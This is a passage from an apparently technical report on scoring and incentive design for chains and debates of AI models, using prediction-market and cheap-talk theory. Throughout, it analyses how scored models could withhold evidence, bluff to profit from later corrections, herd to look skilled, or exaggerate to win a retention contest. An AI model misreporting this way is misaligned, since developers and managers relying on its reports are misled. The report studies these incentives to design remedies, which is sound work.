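In the other case, the signals are ingredients of the outcome, like the filter and the fan, and are independent before anyone knows the outcome. Informative signals cannot belong to both groups, because symptoms have a common cause and so tend to agree even before the outcome is known. Ingredients become related once it is known. For example, if the prototype failed and its filter works, the fan must be at fault.

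Under the logarithmic score, reporters with conditionally independent evidence all reveal it honestly at their first opportunity. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium, provided that every signal is informative and no two signals lead to the same belief. If the evidence is unconditionally independent, honesty is not an equilibrium when anyone has more than one turn. If the turns also never end, reporters do not reveal all their evidence within a finite number of reports in any equilibrium.

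The signals in the herding model were symptoms. Each pointed to the true outcome two times in three, and the estimate started at 0.5. If Alice has a favourable signal and the company uses the logarithmic score, she earns 0.057 on average by reporting it at once and 0.050 by waiting for Bob. Waiting earns less because Bob's signal will probably agree with hers, so he is likely to report much of what she knows before she does. If she pretends that her signal was unfavourable, Bob believes her, and she corrects the estimate after he reports, she earns 0.032 on average.

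With ingredients, Alice's test result makes Bob's more valuable, although it does not help anyone predict his. Once he knows that the filter works, the outcome depends on the fan. Alice therefore prefers to learn his result before she reveals her own.

Gao and colleagues describe every equilibrium when the evidence is independent and the number of turns is finite. A reporter whose last turn comes after another's reveals nothing until the other has finished. In the two-round debate, the analyst would wait for the researcher's second report and the forecaster would wait for the analyst's, so neither would reveal any of their own evidence in the first round. All the evidence would still be revealed by the end, so the second round would correct the estimate and could make the debate look productive.

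*The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) helps identify which case applies by distinguishing noisy measurements of an outcome from predictions that people make using different attributes, such as a car's age, mileage and condition. For yes-or-no predictions of the second kind, it cites a proof by Hong and Page that conditional independence is almost impossible. A chain in which each model reads a different sample of customer reviews is closer to noisy measurement, the safe case. An orchestrator that assigns price, production and competition to separate specialists is dividing the question by attribute. This does no harm if each specialist reports once, but it gives specialists a reason to withhold information if the orchestrator scores them over several rounds.

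### Substitutes and complements

Much real evidence mixes symptoms and ingredients, so researchers have looked for a more general test. In *Informational Substitutes* (2017), Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner propose one based on how much each piece of evidence improves the score. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if each improves the score less once the other is known, and complements if each improves it more. In the herding example, a signal improves the score by 0.057 for the first reporter and 0.050 for the second, so the signals are substitutes. In the prototype example, a test result improves the score by 0.0625 before the other result is known and 0.125 afterwards, so the results are complements.

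Chen and Waggoner show that, under strict, strong forms of these conditions, traders with substitutes rush to reveal their evidence in every equilibrium, while traders with complements delay as long as possible. Whether pieces of evidence are substitutes or complements depends on the scoring rule as well as the evidence, so a developer who changes the rule can change which models have a reason to wait.

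Chen and colleagues define a complementarity coefficient, which is the sum of what each reporter's evidence is worth alone, divided by what all the evidence is worth together. For the prototype, it is (0.0625 + 0.0625) ÷ 0.1875, or 2/3. A value below 1 indicates complements, and a value above 1 indicates substitutes. A developer could estimate the coefficient on past questions by giving a forecaster each model's evidence separately and then all of it together. This estimate would be an average, so it could miss individual questions on which a model benefits from holding back.

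Evidence can also be neither substitutes nor complements. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Optimizing Bayesian Information Revelation Strategy in Prediction Markets*, show that Alice sometimes does best by revealing part of what she knows, even if it is a single yes or no. She might disclose a failed test on some occasions and say nothing on others. Her best strategy depends on the curve that relates Bob's expected gain to his belief about her evidence. She should stay silent if the curve bends upward throughout, as m² ÷ 4 does, and reveal everything if it bends downward throughout. If it bends both ways, partial disclosure can be best. They give an efficient method for approximating Alice's best strategy when she has a small, fixed number of possible signals. Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues (2020) write that Chen and Waggoner's work leaves open a major problem, which is how to tell in general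 whether evidence is substitutes, complements or neither.

### Forecasts of a quantity

Two measurements of the same thing need not be substitutes. Ban imagines an instrument that always errs by the same unknown amount, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Anyone who sees one high and one low reading can average them to get the exact value. An expert takes a reading on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert takes another on Tuesday. If she publishes her Sunday reading, the public has a 50 percent chance of knowing the exact value on Monday. If she withholds it, she has a 75 percent chance of being able to announce the value on Tuesday, so under the logarithmic score she should not be truthful on Sunday.

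Ban then works out the case in which Alice and Bob estimate a quantity, such as first-year sales, with normally distributed errors. Each reports a bell curve instead of a single probability. The result depends on how accurate each of them is and on the correlation between their errors.

Under the logarithmic score, honesty is best only if the errors are not too strongly correlated, either positively or negatively. If Alice and Bob have no common starting estimate and Alice's typical error is half of Bob's, she should be honest for correlations between −0.37 and 0.5. A strong negative correlation makes their evidence complementary, because combining the estimates cancels the errors. With a correlation above 0.5, Bob's estimate gets a negative weight in the best combination, since it is useful only as a gauge of the error he shares with Alice. If both are equally accurate, the range is wider,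 and Alice should be honest for any correlation from −0.5 up to, but not including, 1.

Under the quadratic score, which is the Brier score applied to a whole curve, Alice's best first report is never honest if Bob trusts her. The penalty for a lie levels off as the lie grows, because a forecast that has already missed badly loses little more by missing further. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty keeps rising with the square of the lie. Bob's combined forecast is narrower than Alice's, and under the quadratic score a narrow forecast that misses scores worse than a broad one. If her lie is big enough, Alice therefore gains more from correcting Bob than she loses by lying. For moderate positive correlations, small lies don't benefit her, so a test for slight exaggeration alone would miss the problem.

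Despite this result, the Brier score can favor honesty in repeated yes-or-no forecasts. In the herding example, it gives Alice 0.028 for honesty, 0.022 for waiting and 0.007 for bluffing. But switching to the logarithmic score would not make Alice honest about the filter, so a developer has to consider the score and the evidence together.

### Payment rules that remove the gain

Ban proposes three remedies, and Ghoneim and Williamson propose a fourth. The table applies them to the prototype example, using the Brier score. It shows Alice's average payoff when the filter has failed and Bob trusts her.

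| Payment rule | Honest at once | Holds back | Bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market scoring rule | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Everyone receives the final score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each reporter receives her worst score | 0.0625 | 0.125 | −0.1875 |
| Reports from Bob's turn onward have a weight of 0.4 | 0.0625 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Comparison with others' uninfluenced estimates | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

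Another option is to give every participant the score of the final estimate (in the table, 0 is a perfect score). Alice then gains nothing by misleading Bob, because any error left in the final estimate worsens her score too. But she also gains nothing by reporting promptly, and a participant with no information receives the same score as everyone else. In a market that pays money, the cost grows with the number of participants. Ban warns against withholding payment from those who only repeat the estimate, because they would start making meaningless changes to it.

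A developer who trains models with numerical rewards does not face that expense, but a shared reward does little to show which stage helped. The rule for a chain is to score every stage on the accuracy of the final estimate and instruct each to disclose its evidence on its first turn. The instruction does not conflict with the reward, because disclosing early does not lower a stage's reward. This works only if no stage can gain in another way.

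If each reporter's reward is the lowest score among her reports, another report can only lower her expected reward, so she reports once and honestly. A reporter who bluffs at first cannot recover the loss with a later report. But the rule still lets a reporter wait for someone else to report first, and it discourages her from reporting evidence that arrives after her first report. It also fails if she can return under another name.

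In a chain, the developer can get the same benefit more simply by giving each model one scored turn and deciding when that turn comes. Alice then cannot wait, and the final estimate for the prototype is still correct because Bob adds his result to hers. However, no model can revise its answer after reading later work. If a debate needs several rounds, a model must be able to skip a turn without scoring zero. Otherwise, the worst-score rule would remove the reward for an honest first report.

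**Discounting later reports.** Ban multiplies each report's score by a weight that falls as the sequence goes on. A reporter receives the weighted score of her own report and pays the weighted score of the one she replaces:

k(new) × S(new report) − k(previous) × S(previous report)

The score must never be positive, a condition the reversed Brier score meets. In the prototype example, Alice prefers honesty if her first report counts more than twice as much as Bob's. For equally accurate normal estimates with no common starting point, under the logarithmic score, the first report must count at least 1 ÷ (2 × (1 + ρ)) times as much as a later one, where ρ is the correlation between the errors. At a correlation of −0.8, this is 2.5 times. Ban shows that for any normal signals that are not perfectly correlated, some discount restores prompt honesty under either score.

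Chen and colleagues had earlier proposed a discount that applies the same weight to the new score and the one it replaces. They prove that, with two traders who have independent evidence, the remaining error shrinks exponentially over the course of the market. Traders can still bluff along the way. Ban's version is meant to remove the motive to bluff entirely, but it gives a small reward to anyone who merely repeats the standing estimate.

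The weights are hard to choose because the necessary discount depends on how the evidence fits together, which a developer seldom knows. A very steep discount is safe in theory, but it leaves little reward for late reporters, who have seen the most. Rewarding speed can also be wasteful. Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu point out in *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* that traders may use up the benefits of a market by competing to update it first.

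Ban suggests reducing the weight with each successive report instead of with time, and reducing it most steeply when news reaches everyone at once. In a debate, first-round answers would then get much more weight than later ones, especially after all the models have received the same new document. A model's final turn still needs enough weight to make careful work worthwhile.

**Comparing reports with estimates that nobody could influence.** Ghoneim and Williamson want honesty to be best even if other reporters are manipulating the market. Ban's remedies are weaker, since they make honesty best only if the others are honest too. Ghoneim and Williamson find that honesty in an ordinary market requires three conditions. Reporters must report in a fixed order. Each must report only once and have no other way to influence the rest. Each must also believe that what she learns from others will not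 make her own estimate worse.

To relax the first two conditions, they ask every reporter for an additional, uninfluenced estimate, which leaves out anything learned from others. The market pays a reporter only for her last report, based on how much it improves on someone else's uninfluenced estimate. The payment uses the comparison most favourable to her, so she gains nothing by waiting for a better moment. In the prototype example, Bob's uninfluenced estimate is 0.5 or 0 depending on the fan, and Alice's reports cannot change it.

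Under this rule, one reporter's payment no longer cancels another's, so the market's worst possible loss grows with the number of reporters. Ghoneim and Williamson argue that no cheaper rule can achieve the same result. With the Brier score and a starting estimate of 0.5, an ordinary market loses at most 0.25 in total, while theirs could pay each reporter up to 1. Their rule also gives whoever makes the uninfluenced estimate no incentive to make it accurate, because that estimate affects only others' payments.

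The final version drops the remaining condition by rewarding a reporter for whichever of its two estimates turns out better. This undoes the guarantee, because a reporter can give 1 as one estimate and 0 as the other, and one of them is certain to be perfect. A developer should therefore adopt the comparison but not the rule of rewarding the better estimate.

The comparison is easier to arrange in software than in a market of people. Before a model reads any handoff, the developer can have it record an estimate from its own evidence, then lock that estimate and use it as a baseline for scoring the others. This takes an extra call to each model, but it also shows how much each model changed its estimate after reading the others' work. A model that knows how the developer will use its baseline could still distort it.

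All four remedies need an outcome to score against, but the company may never learn whether a cancelled launch would have succeeded. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2023) presents a way to reward truthful reports without knowing the outcome. Its guarantee relies on signals that are independent given the truth, so it does not cover evidence like the filter and fan tests.

### A number that hides the evidence

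Even honest reporters can fail to share what they know if each report can contain only one number. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, describe a market on whether a candidate will win a presidential election. A local voter knows whether the candidate will win the Iowa caucus. A political analyst knows whether the national result will match the Iowa result, but not what either will be. Together they know whether the candidate will win the election, but each alone puts the probability at 0.5 whatever their information, so both can report honestly forever without changing the estimate.

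A result by the economist Michael Ostrovsky identifies when this can happen. Under a condition called separability, a market with endless turns eventually reflects everything its traders know, in every equilibrium. Without separability, traders can remain stuck if they start with certain beliefs. The Iowa market does not meet this condition. Adding a second market on the caucus result solves the problem, because the analyst can learn from the voter's report there which way to move the election estimate.

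A chain can do the same by including intermediate findings in its handoffs. For the prototype, Alice would report separately on whether the filter works, and the company would check her answer against a later inspection. If her whole reward is a proper score on that report, she has no reason to hide the filter's failure from Bob.

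## Theory of models that care about the final decision

A proper score keeps Alice honest about the filter only if the score is her only incentive. If the product team has instructed her to get the prototype approved, she may hide the failure even when she reports only once and never gets to correct anyone. Economists have studied advisers like her since the early 1980s, usually without a scoring rule, so that the adviser gains only from the listener's decision.

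### What an interested adviser can convey

Suppose the manager has to decide what share of a factory to reserve for the air purifier. Demand will fill a share θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the analyst model knows it. The manager wants to reserve exactly θ. The analyst wants 0.1 more. If the manager reserves y, their losses are

Manager: (y − θ)²

Analyst: (y − θ − 0.1)²

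The analyst faces no direct penalty for sending any particular message, and nobody can check it. Economists call this cheap talk. Exact honesty can't last, because if the manager believed every figure, the analyst would add 0.1 to each. A manager who realized this would subtract 0.1, and the analyst would then have a reason to add 0.2. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a sender in this position in effect ends up reporting only which interval the state lies in.

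Suppose the analyst says "low" when θ is below a cutoff c and "high" when it is above. The manager's best responses are the midpoints of the two intervals, c/2 and (1 + c)/2. An analyst exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between them, so the share it wants has to lie halfway between the two:

c + 0.1 = (1 + 2c) ÷ 4

The solution is c = 0.3, and the manager reserves 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the analyst knows θ is 0.25, its ideal reserve is 0.35, but it still reports "low" because the two actions are so far apart that 0.65 is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is.

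Finer messages are impossible with this bias, because the same indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one before by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three intervals would need a total length of more than 1.2, but the whole range has length 1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two intervals don't fit, and the manager learns nothing.

The vague message leaves the manager with an average squared error of 0.031, compared with 0.083 if the analyst said nothing. The analyst's average loss is always 0.01 more than the manager's, so the analyst would also be better off if it could commit to reporting θ exactly. A manager who took the analyst's inflated figures at face value would lose only about 0.01. But doing so is risky when the bias is large. With a bias of 0.5, the manager would lose 0.17, twice as much as by ignoring the analyst.

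In the two-message equilibrium, the analyst withholds detail but never states a falsehood, so someone checking its handoffs for false claims would find none. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats a middle case, in which senders can lie but lying lowers their payoff. In that case, they inflate their claims.

### Passing the message down a chain

Now suppose the analyst's message reaches the manager through a forecaster model that has no evidence of its own but has a preference about the factory. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) analyses chains in which every stage may want to influence the last reader's action. The analysis begins with pure equilibria, where each stage follows a fixed rule for turning what it hears into what it passes on. In these equilibria, intermediaries can't improve on direct talk, and their order makes no difference.

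With fixed rules, each message from the analyst leads to one definite action, so the analyst faces the same choice as in direct talk and the cutoff is still 0.3. For an intermediary, relaying the message only has to be at least as good as changing it. Suppose an intermediary's ideal reserve is θ + β. After "low", the expected value of θ is 0.15, and the intermediary prefers a reserve of 0.15 to one of 0.65 as long as β is at most 0.25. After "high", it relays faithfully if β is at least −0.25. These conditions depend on each intermediary's own bias and not on its position, so the order of the intermediaries doesn't matter. Every extra stage adds a condition, so lengthening the chain can only remove equilibria.

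An intermediary with a bias of 0.2, twice the analyst's, still relays the message faithfully, because the only lie available to it would move the decision further than it wants. One with a bias of 0.3 would always report "high", so the manager would ignore the message, however reliable the other stages were.

These results can fail when a stage randomizes. Suppose the analyst wants the manager to reserve 0.3 less than θ, while the forecaster wants 0.1 more. With a bias of 0.3, the analyst could convey nothing by reporting directly to the manager. But formulas in the *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) give an equilibrium in which the analyst conveys some information through the forecaster. The analyst reports "high" only when θ is above 0.8. The forecaster always passes on "high" but changes "low" to "high" with probability 0.375.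 The manager reserves 0.4 after "low" and 0.6 after "high".

The false "high" messages make "high" weaker evidence that θ is high. When θ is 0.9, the analyst's ideal reserve is 0.6. If "high" reliably meant that θ was above 0.8, the manager would reserve 0.9, and the analyst would do better by sending "low", which leads to 0.4. Because the manager knows that many "high" messages began as "low", she reserves only 0.6, the analyst's ideal. The forecaster is willing to randomize because its ideal reserve after "low" is 0.5, halfway between the two actions. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2024) explains more generally that a go-between who garbles messages lets a sender influence beliefs without making them too extreme. Alonso (2022) also identifies noise as a driver of the gains from mediation.

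Here the manager benefits slightly from a stage that distorts, because an unbiased forecaster would relay everything faithfully and so convey no information. The distortion lowers her average squared error from 0.083 to 0.073.

The order of the intermediaries now also matters. Suppose we add another intermediary whose ideal decision, like the analyst's, is 0.3 below θ. If it comes before the forecaster, it receives "high" only when θ is above 0.8, so its expected θ is 0.9 and its ideal decision is 0.6. It therefore relays the message. If it comes after the forecaster, the "high" it receives is less informative, so its expected θ is only 0.6 and its ideal decision is 0.3. It therefore changes the message to "low", and the equilibrium no longer holds.

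Ambrus and colleagues argue that nobody has to randomize deliberately for a forecaster to lie with a probability of 0.375. If the others are slightly unsure how biased the forecaster is, it can follow a fixed rule for each possible bias and produce nearly the same result. A developer who wanted the effect could add the randomness in software, but would still need to know the analyst's bias to set the right amount.

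Parallel relays can also limit distortion by biased intermediaries. In an example from the same appendix, a sender with a bias of 0.1 has to communicate through two intermediaries with a bias of 0.8, either of which would ruin the message if it were the only relay. If both hear the sender and report separately, the receiver can still learn whether the state is above or below 0.3. When the reports disagree, the receiver assumes the state is 0, which is the worst result for both intermediaries. Neither therefore gains by lying alone, though both could still report "high" every time.

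The threat also works only if disagreement proves that someone lied. Migrow (2018), in *Designing Communication Hierarchies*, studied experts who each have their own noisy evidence and may disagree honestly. In his example, θ is again uniform, and two experts each see a favourable signal with probability θ. Both want the action to exceed θ by b. If they report separately, both are truthful only when b is at most 1/8, and one of them can be truthful for b up to 1/6. If the first reports to the second, who tells the manager only whether both signals were unfavourable, the scheme works for b up to 3/16. The pooled message moves the manager's action from 1/4 to 5/8, so a lie overshoots the action the experts want by more than a lie about one signal would.

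At a bias of 0.15, the manager's average squared error is 0.052 when the experts report in a line and 0.056 when they report separately. An independent ensemble, which protects against cascades, is therefore not always the best design when its members share a bias. The manager does better with separate reports when the biases are very small. Migrow recommends grouping experts with similar biases under one leader, who passes on a coarse summary.

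A chain can lose information when its members have different preferences. *Word of Mouth when Talk is Cheap* (Redlicki, 2015) models consumers, both enthusiasts and sceptics, who pass on news of a product's quality. If the two types' preferences are close enough and certain other conditions hold, consumers can pass the truth along the whole chain. However, there is always another equilibrium in which they tell the truth to their own type and send meaningless messages to the other.

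### Evidence that a stage can hide but not fake

Suppose the researcher model holds a signed order from a retailer, which it can forward or leave out but can't alter. If the model reports directly to a manager who knows that it has full information, it has to disclose everything, because the manager will assume that anything left out is as bad as possible for the model's case.

Squintani (2024) proved in *Persuasion in Networks* that this argument extends to a chain only if every stage is biased in the same direction relative to the decision-maker. If the researcher wants a bigger launch and the analyst a smaller one, a missing document could be bad news that the researcher hid or good news that the analyst hid, so the manager can't assume the worst for both. If the biases are large enough, she receives no information.

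The advice for a developer depends on what the stages pass on. Opposed biases helped the manager in the cheap-talk example, but when stages pass on verifiable documents, adding a sceptic to balance an enthusiast can stop a document from reaching the manager. A log of what each stage received would fix this, because the manager could then tell which stage withheld the document. The manager must also know that evidence exists, because otherwise a researcher's silence could mean that it found nothing.

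### Choosing which evidence to create

A stage can have still more influence if it decides what to test. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits to a test before seeing the result and then reports the result truthfully. Suppose the launch has a 0.30 chance of success, the manager will approve it at 0.50 or above, and the researcher wants approval regardless. The researcher can choose a test that always gives a favourable result if the launch would succeed, and gives one three times in seven if it would fail. A favourable result then raises the probability of success to exactly 0.50, so the researcher gets approval 60 percent of the time. The manager is no better off than she would be without the test, even though the researcher reports the result truthfully.

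In a hierarchy, the researcher may have to satisfy a model stricter than the next one up. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* identifies two natural strategies that lead to the same payoffs: persuade the next person up, or persuade the least persuadable person in the hierarchy. Suppose the analyst supports a launch once the estimate reaches 0.60, and the forecaster once it reaches 0.75. If the researcher aims for 0.75, it succeeds 40 percent of the time. If it aims for 0.60, it satisfies the analyst 50 percent of the time. The analyst, which now supports the launch, can then run a further test that reaches 0.75 80 percent of the time, so the total is again 40 percent.

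The strict forecaster helps the manager. All the launches that would succeed still go ahead, but failed launches fall from 30 to 10 per 100 proposals. An earlier stage with a higher standard than the manager's can therefore improve the final decision, provided that the stage can block a proposal.

The researcher can design the test to leave out whatever a later stage would want to suppress. Majid Mahzoon and colleagues show that, in a hierarchy of this kind, it is enough to consider equilibria in which only the first sender conceals anything. In such an equilibrium, an auditor who compared the later handoffs would find nothing missing, and would have to examine which searches the researcher chose to run. The researcher can also build any useful garbling into the test, so a single mediator never benefits the sender in the model that Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022) study in *Bayesian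 Persuasion with Mediators*. They found that adding a second mediator can improve the sender's result.

### Wanting to look skilled

A developer may keep, promote or trust models based on how skilled they seem. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed that concern for reputation can produce herding even among people who don't care what anyone decides.

Suppose forecasters A and B say in turn whether a launch will succeed, starting from even odds. Each is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and neither knows which. Skilled forecasters all see the same signal, which is right 70 percent of the time, while unskilled ones see a coin toss. The manager assumes that both report their signals. After the launch, she would put the probability that B is skilled at these values:

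| Result | B agreed with A | B disagreed with A |
|---|---|---|
| B was right | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| B was wrong | 0.53 | 0.20 |

B's reputation started at 0.50. It rises if B agrees with A and both are wrong, and falls if B disagrees with A and is right, because two skilled forecasters never disagree. B should therefore copy A even if it is sure that A is wrong. A manager who understands this learns nothing from B's answer.

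The result depends on skilled forecasters making the same mistakes. If their signals were independent given the outcome, B's reputation would be 0.58 after a correct answer and 0.38 after a wrong one, whatever A had said. B would then give whichever answer it thought more likely. Language models that share training data may tend to make the same mistakes, so a developer who treats agreement between them as a sign of quality could be rewarding imitation. Imitation looks the same as honest herding in the final output. Asking B for an estimate that can't affect its reputation would help to distinguish them.

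In 2006 Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen compared two ways of rewarding professional forecasters. In one, a judge uses the forecast and the outcome to assess the forecaster's skill. Suppose the consensus for first-year sales is 50,000, a forecaster's own evidence points to 70,000, and the two deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 60,000. A judge who expects honesty can infer from it that the evidence pointed to 70,000, and will think less of the forecaster if sales turn out to be far from 70,000. But the forecaster expects sales of 60,000, and so wants the judge to infer that the evidence pointed to 60,000. The forecaster therefore reports 55,000, which is closer to the consensus than the honest forecast.

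This shading works only while the judge expects honesty. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that once the judge accounts for the forecaster's motive, forecasts become imprecise instead of shaded, much as in cheap talk.

Their other case is a contest in which the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. Forecasters exaggerate their differences from the consensus, because a forecaster close to it has to share the chance of winning. Suppose ten models all believe that a launch has a 0.60 chance of success, and the developer keeps whichever model gets the best Brier score. If all ten report 0.60, each has a one-in-ten chance of being kept. If one reports 0.61 instead, it wins outright when the launch succeeds, so it believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning. Reporting 1 would give it the same chance. The prize therefore rewards misreporting, even though the Brier score itself is proper.

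The developer can avoid the contest by adjusting each model's influence based on its own score instead of its rank. In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers studied forecasters who want to maximize their credibility in a system that learns whom to trust. They showed that designing such a system to reward honesty is closely related to designing a proper scoring rule.

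### Stakes outside the forecast

A forecaster who reports repeatedly can bluff within one market, but one who reports only once may have interests in another market. Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami analysed a trader who takes part in two markets in *Composition of Markets with Conflicting Incentives* (2010). Their example has four equally likely states, which could be the regions where the air purifier might sell best. Alice knows whether the best region is in the north or the south, and Bob knows whether it is in the east or the west.

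The company first asks Alice whether the region is in the north, then asks which of the four regions it is, with Bob answering before Alice. Under the logarithmic score, Alice earns 0.69 on the first question if she reveals what she knows, but Bob can then name the region and leave her nothing to add. If she leaves the first estimate at 0.5, she earns nothing on that question and 0.69 on the second. She therefore prefers to withhold what she knows whenever the first question carries less weight than the second. The final answer about the region is correct either way, so the people harmed are those who relied on the first forecast. A developer who uses the same model in two related chains could create this motive even if the scoring in each chain is sound.

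A stake in the estimate itself has a different effect. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, models two participants, Alice and Bob, who each report once under the logarithmic market scoring rule. Alice also earns more the higher the final estimate is. She could be, for example, a drug company that takes part in a flu forecast on which a health agency bases its vaccine orders.

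Suppose that Alice and Bob receive the two-in-three signals from the herding model, and that Alice gains 0.02 for each percentage point on the final estimate. Bob's estimate is 30 points higher if he believes that her signal is favourable than if he believes it is unfavourable, and this difference is worth 0.60 to her. With an unfavourable signal, her honest report is 0.33. Reporting 0.67 instead would lower her expected score by only 0.23, so she would lie, and Bob would have no reason to believe a report of 0.67.

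Alice can still prove that she has good news by overshooting. By reporting 0.83, she would lose 0.60 if she had bad news, which cancels the whole gain, but only 0.08 if she had good news. She therefore reports 0.83 after good news and 0.33 after bad news, and Bob works out her signal and reaches the correct final estimate. Chen and colleagues show that the condition for this is that Alice is willing to go at least as high with good news as with bad news. In a later version, Chen and Gao note that there are also equilibria in which Alice gives the same report whatever she knows, but they argue that two of the informative equilibria are more natural.

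Alice's exaggeration misleads nobody as long as Bob knows about her stake. If he mistook her report of 0.83 for her honest belief and had a favourable signal himself, he would report 0.91 instead of 0.80. Doubt about whether she has a stake also does harm. An Alice with no stake reports 0.67 after good news, and an Alice with a stake and bad news can imitate her. She loses 0.23 by doing so but can gain up to 0.60. Chen and colleagues prove that, when there is such doubt, some information is always lost if the stake is large enough. This is a reason to show later models the instructions that earlier ones received, which AISI's software removes from the shared history.

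Some forecasters can also affect what they forecast, as a model does if it helps carry out the launch. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das describe two traders who forecast a result and then determine it by voting. When both are likely to trade, the first signals which way to vote and the second follows. Their forecast comes true, but it reveals nothing about what either knew beforehand.

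### Paying the forecaster to cancel its interest

The people who know most about a decision often have a stake in it. Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes compensating them rather than refusing to consult them. Suppose the manager will launch if the analyst's estimate is at least 0.60. The analyst receives the negative Brier score, and a launch is worth another 0.20 to it. If it believes 0.50, reporting 0.60 lowers its expected score by 0.01 but secures the launch. It would also report 0.60 with any belief between about 0.15 and 0.60.

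The remedy is to deduct 0.20 from the analyst's score whenever the company launches. The deduction cancels the analyst's benefit from a launch, so only the Brier score influences the report. Boutilier proves that every rule that guarantees honesty is a proper score minus the forecaster's own benefit from the decision taken. A human expert might refuse to take part on these terms, in which case the manager could instead add 0.20 to the score when she doesn't launch, which gives the same incentive.

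To set the deduction, the designer must know how much the forecaster values each decision under each outcome. A division head might gain influence from a launch but lose it if the product fails, so a single value for "launch" would not be enough. Like the remedies for bluffing, the rule also needs an outcome to score against, even if the manager cancels the launch.

Knowing the benefits approximately reduces the incentive to misreport, but even a small remaining benefit can lead to a large misreport. If the designer knows each benefit to within a range of width δ, a forecaster can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, or δ if the designer picks the same point in every range, such as the middle. If the designer deducts 0.15 instead of 0.20, the remaining benefit is only 0.05, but the analyst would still report 0.60 with any belief above 0.38. Multiplying the Brier score by five would raise that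 limit to 0.50. Boutilier suggests making the score stricter only near the cutoff, since a misreport that doesn't change the decision doesn't harm the manager.

The designer doesn't have to reveal the cutoff if it promises to deduct whatever benefit the forecaster gets from the manager's final decision, and the forecaster can verify that decision. Keeping the cutoff secret without this deduction would weaken the forecaster's motive to misreport but not remove it, because the forecaster could guess where the cutoff lies.

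In a chain, a later stage may also overturn the decision implied by an earlier report. Suppose the company pays the analyst 0.20 for any estimate below 0.60, to compensate for a lost launch. An analyst that expects the forecaster to raise the estimate anyway can report 0.59, collect the payment and still get its launch. A developer should therefore base the adjustment on the company's final decision, not on the decision implied by the stage's own estimate.

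Boutilier found that in a market where each expert pays the one before, the organizer has to add a subsidy that grows with the number of experts. Rewarding models in points instead of money avoids that expense, as it does with a shared final score. Even if language models respond to such rewards, the developer has to know each model's stake in the decision. A stake is easy to find when it is written into a prompt, but a preference that a model acquired in training may not appear in any instruction.

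## Evidence from people in laboratories and markets

Cascade theory predicts how people use private signals, which researchers can rarely observe outside a laboratory. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the first laboratory test in 1997. They chose one of two urns at random and asked six people in turn to guess which it was. Each person knew all the earlier guesses and privately saw one ball, which pointed to the right urn two times in three. A correct guess earned money. The starting odds were even, so the set-up matches the launch example with verdicts as handoffs.

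In theory, nearly every sequence of six guesses should end in a cascade that nobody breaks. Goeree and colleagues counted such cascades in 64 percent of Anderson and Holt's 45 sequences, and cascades that formed and then broke in another 27 percent. When the ball people drew contradicted the cascade, they followed the ball more than a quarter of the time. When it agreed with the cascade, nearly 5 percent still guessed against both, which looks like error.

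A cascade has little time to collapse in six turns, so Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 students, with signals that were right either five times in nine or two times in three. A cascade formed and lasted to the end in only 17 of the 206 shorter sequences and 8 of the 116 longer ones. The rest went through repeated cycles of cascades forming and collapsing. Sequences of 40 students with the weaker signal averaged 7.5 cascades, each lasting about two turns. With the stronger signal, they averaged 3.7 cascades, each lasting about eight turns.

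Breaks were more likely to correct a wrong cascade than to overturn a correct one. The next cascade was wrong less than 6 percent of the time after a correct cascade broke, and right 21 percent of the time after a wrong one broke. But almost four in five of the wrong cascades that broke formed again on the same wrong answer.

Rewarding agreement can also produce cascades. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the basic experiment, added a version that rewarded people for conforming to others' reports, and observed substantial cascades. The reward for conforming is a selection benefit, so matching answers in this version may not reflect what people believed about the urn.

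### Why human noise keeps information flowing

People break a cascade more often when their own signal contradicts it, so their answers carry some information, unlike the answers in a theoretical cascade. In Goeree and colleagues' data, 84 percent of those who broke a cascade had a contrary signal.

The launch example shows how much this matters. After two answers of "likely", the odds of success are 4 to 1. Suppose that the third person answers "unlikely" 25 percent of the time with an unfavourable signal and 5 percent of the time with a favourable one, roughly as in Anderson and Holt's experiment. If the launch is going to fail, the chance of hearing "unlikely" is

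(2/3 × 0.25) + (1/3 × 0.05) = 0.18

If it is going to succeed, the chance is 0.12. An answer of "unlikely" therefore lowers the odds to about 2.5 to 1, and "likely" raises them slightly, to 4.3 to 1. If the third person had always copied, neither answer would have changed the odds. People also break the cascade more often when it is wrong, so over a long sequence the evidence gradually moves towards the truth.

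Goeree and colleagues model people who can make any mistake, but who make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it. They prove that beliefs in an endless sequence of such people converge on the truth, provided everyone knows how error-prone the others are and allows for it. People in the experiment seemed to treat a break from the run of earlier choices as informative, since about 75 percent of the choices made straight after a break matched the chooser's own signal.

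The noise shrinks when signals improve, because people lose more on average by going against two good signals. In one extra session, Goeree and colleagues used signals that were right three times in four, and cascades lasted to the end in 28 of 30 sequences of 20 decisions. So the correction was weakest where each person was best informed, although cascades are also right more often when signals are good.

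### How far people trust their own evidence

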